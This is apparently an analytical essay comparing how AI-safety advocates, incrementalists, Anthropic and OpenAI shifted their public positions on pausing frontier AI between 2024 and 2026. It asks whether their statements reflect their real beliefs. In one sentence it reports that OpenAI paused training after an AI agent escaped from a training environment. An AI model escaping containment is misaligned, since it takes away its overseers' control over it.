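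Halt advocates also had to account for support they had not expected. In January 2024 MIRI thought policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, partly because a treaty seemed hard to achieve. Since then two leading developers have called for the means to slow down, and 22 national leaders and ministers have called for control of frontier AI. This should make an agreement look somewhat more achievable, though the two leaders whose agreement matters most were not among the 22, and MIRI also has to count faster AI progress as bad news. MIRI treated Anthropic's June statement as a campaigning opportunity and did not say whether it had become more hopeful.

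Incrementalists also had disappointments. New York weakened its act, OpenAI released models without publishing the risk tiers it had promised, and the leading companies weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Most incrementalists responded by asking for stronger laws. That is a reasonable response to a weak law, but it can hide a loss of confidence. People can keep asking for the next step long after they conclude that the steps are coming too slowly. Unusually, the sponsors admitted the problem openly in their September statement.

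### Public positions and private beliefs

All of these comparisons rely on statements that people wrote to persuade somebody, and such statements can be misleading. For example, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it presented disclosure as good policy and listed only modest improvements. In June 2026, Amodei wrote of transparency laws and similar measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." If Anthropic already thought so in 2025, its demands changed more than its beliefs, mainly because it revised its estimate of what governments would accept. But in the same essay Amodei says that transparency was the right approach at the time because the risks were still unclear. Both reasons could be true, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

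Critics have suggested a commercial motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for the option to pause only days after it reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. A warning that Anthropic's AI may soon be able to build its own successor is also a claim about how capable that AI is. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic believed the warning.

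The employees who signed the July appeal faced the same suspicion. One of them, Robert O'Callahan, replied that he had signed because "I agree with the statement" and that every signatory he knew was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he suspected that some people preferred to look for hidden motives because they would find it disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. His account is reasonable evidence about the signatories he knew but weaker evidence about the other thousand or so.

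Actions that put a company at a disadvantage are more informative than statements. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". It also gave its competitors a record of its progress. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. However, the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic in November of racing towards the self-improvement that the company had warned about. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet stopped at a limit that it agreed with a competitor.

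OpenAI says in its published principles that it will be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". It also expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, so its November proposal was less of a departure than it seemed.

MIRI's public statements may reflect its views better than the companies' statements reflect theirs, because MIRI decided in 2024 not to soften its message to gain influence. But MIRI has spent two years asking for a halt and raises money on that basis, so it would find it hard to announce that a disclosure law had changed its mind. The incrementalist groups that campaigned for the laws would find it just as hard to say that the laws had made little difference.

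The usual way to measure a change of mind is to ask the same people the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with AI experts and skilled forecasters in summer 2025 and again in May 2026, a period that includes the passage of both laws. Transformer reported that they raised their estimates of AI's importance in 2040 by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on average, on a scale where 5 is a briefly fashionable technology and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. MIRI has promoted a similar before-and-after survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard. Nobody seems to have run such a survey on the campaigners, asking how likely they thought laws like SB 53 were to lead to adequate rules.
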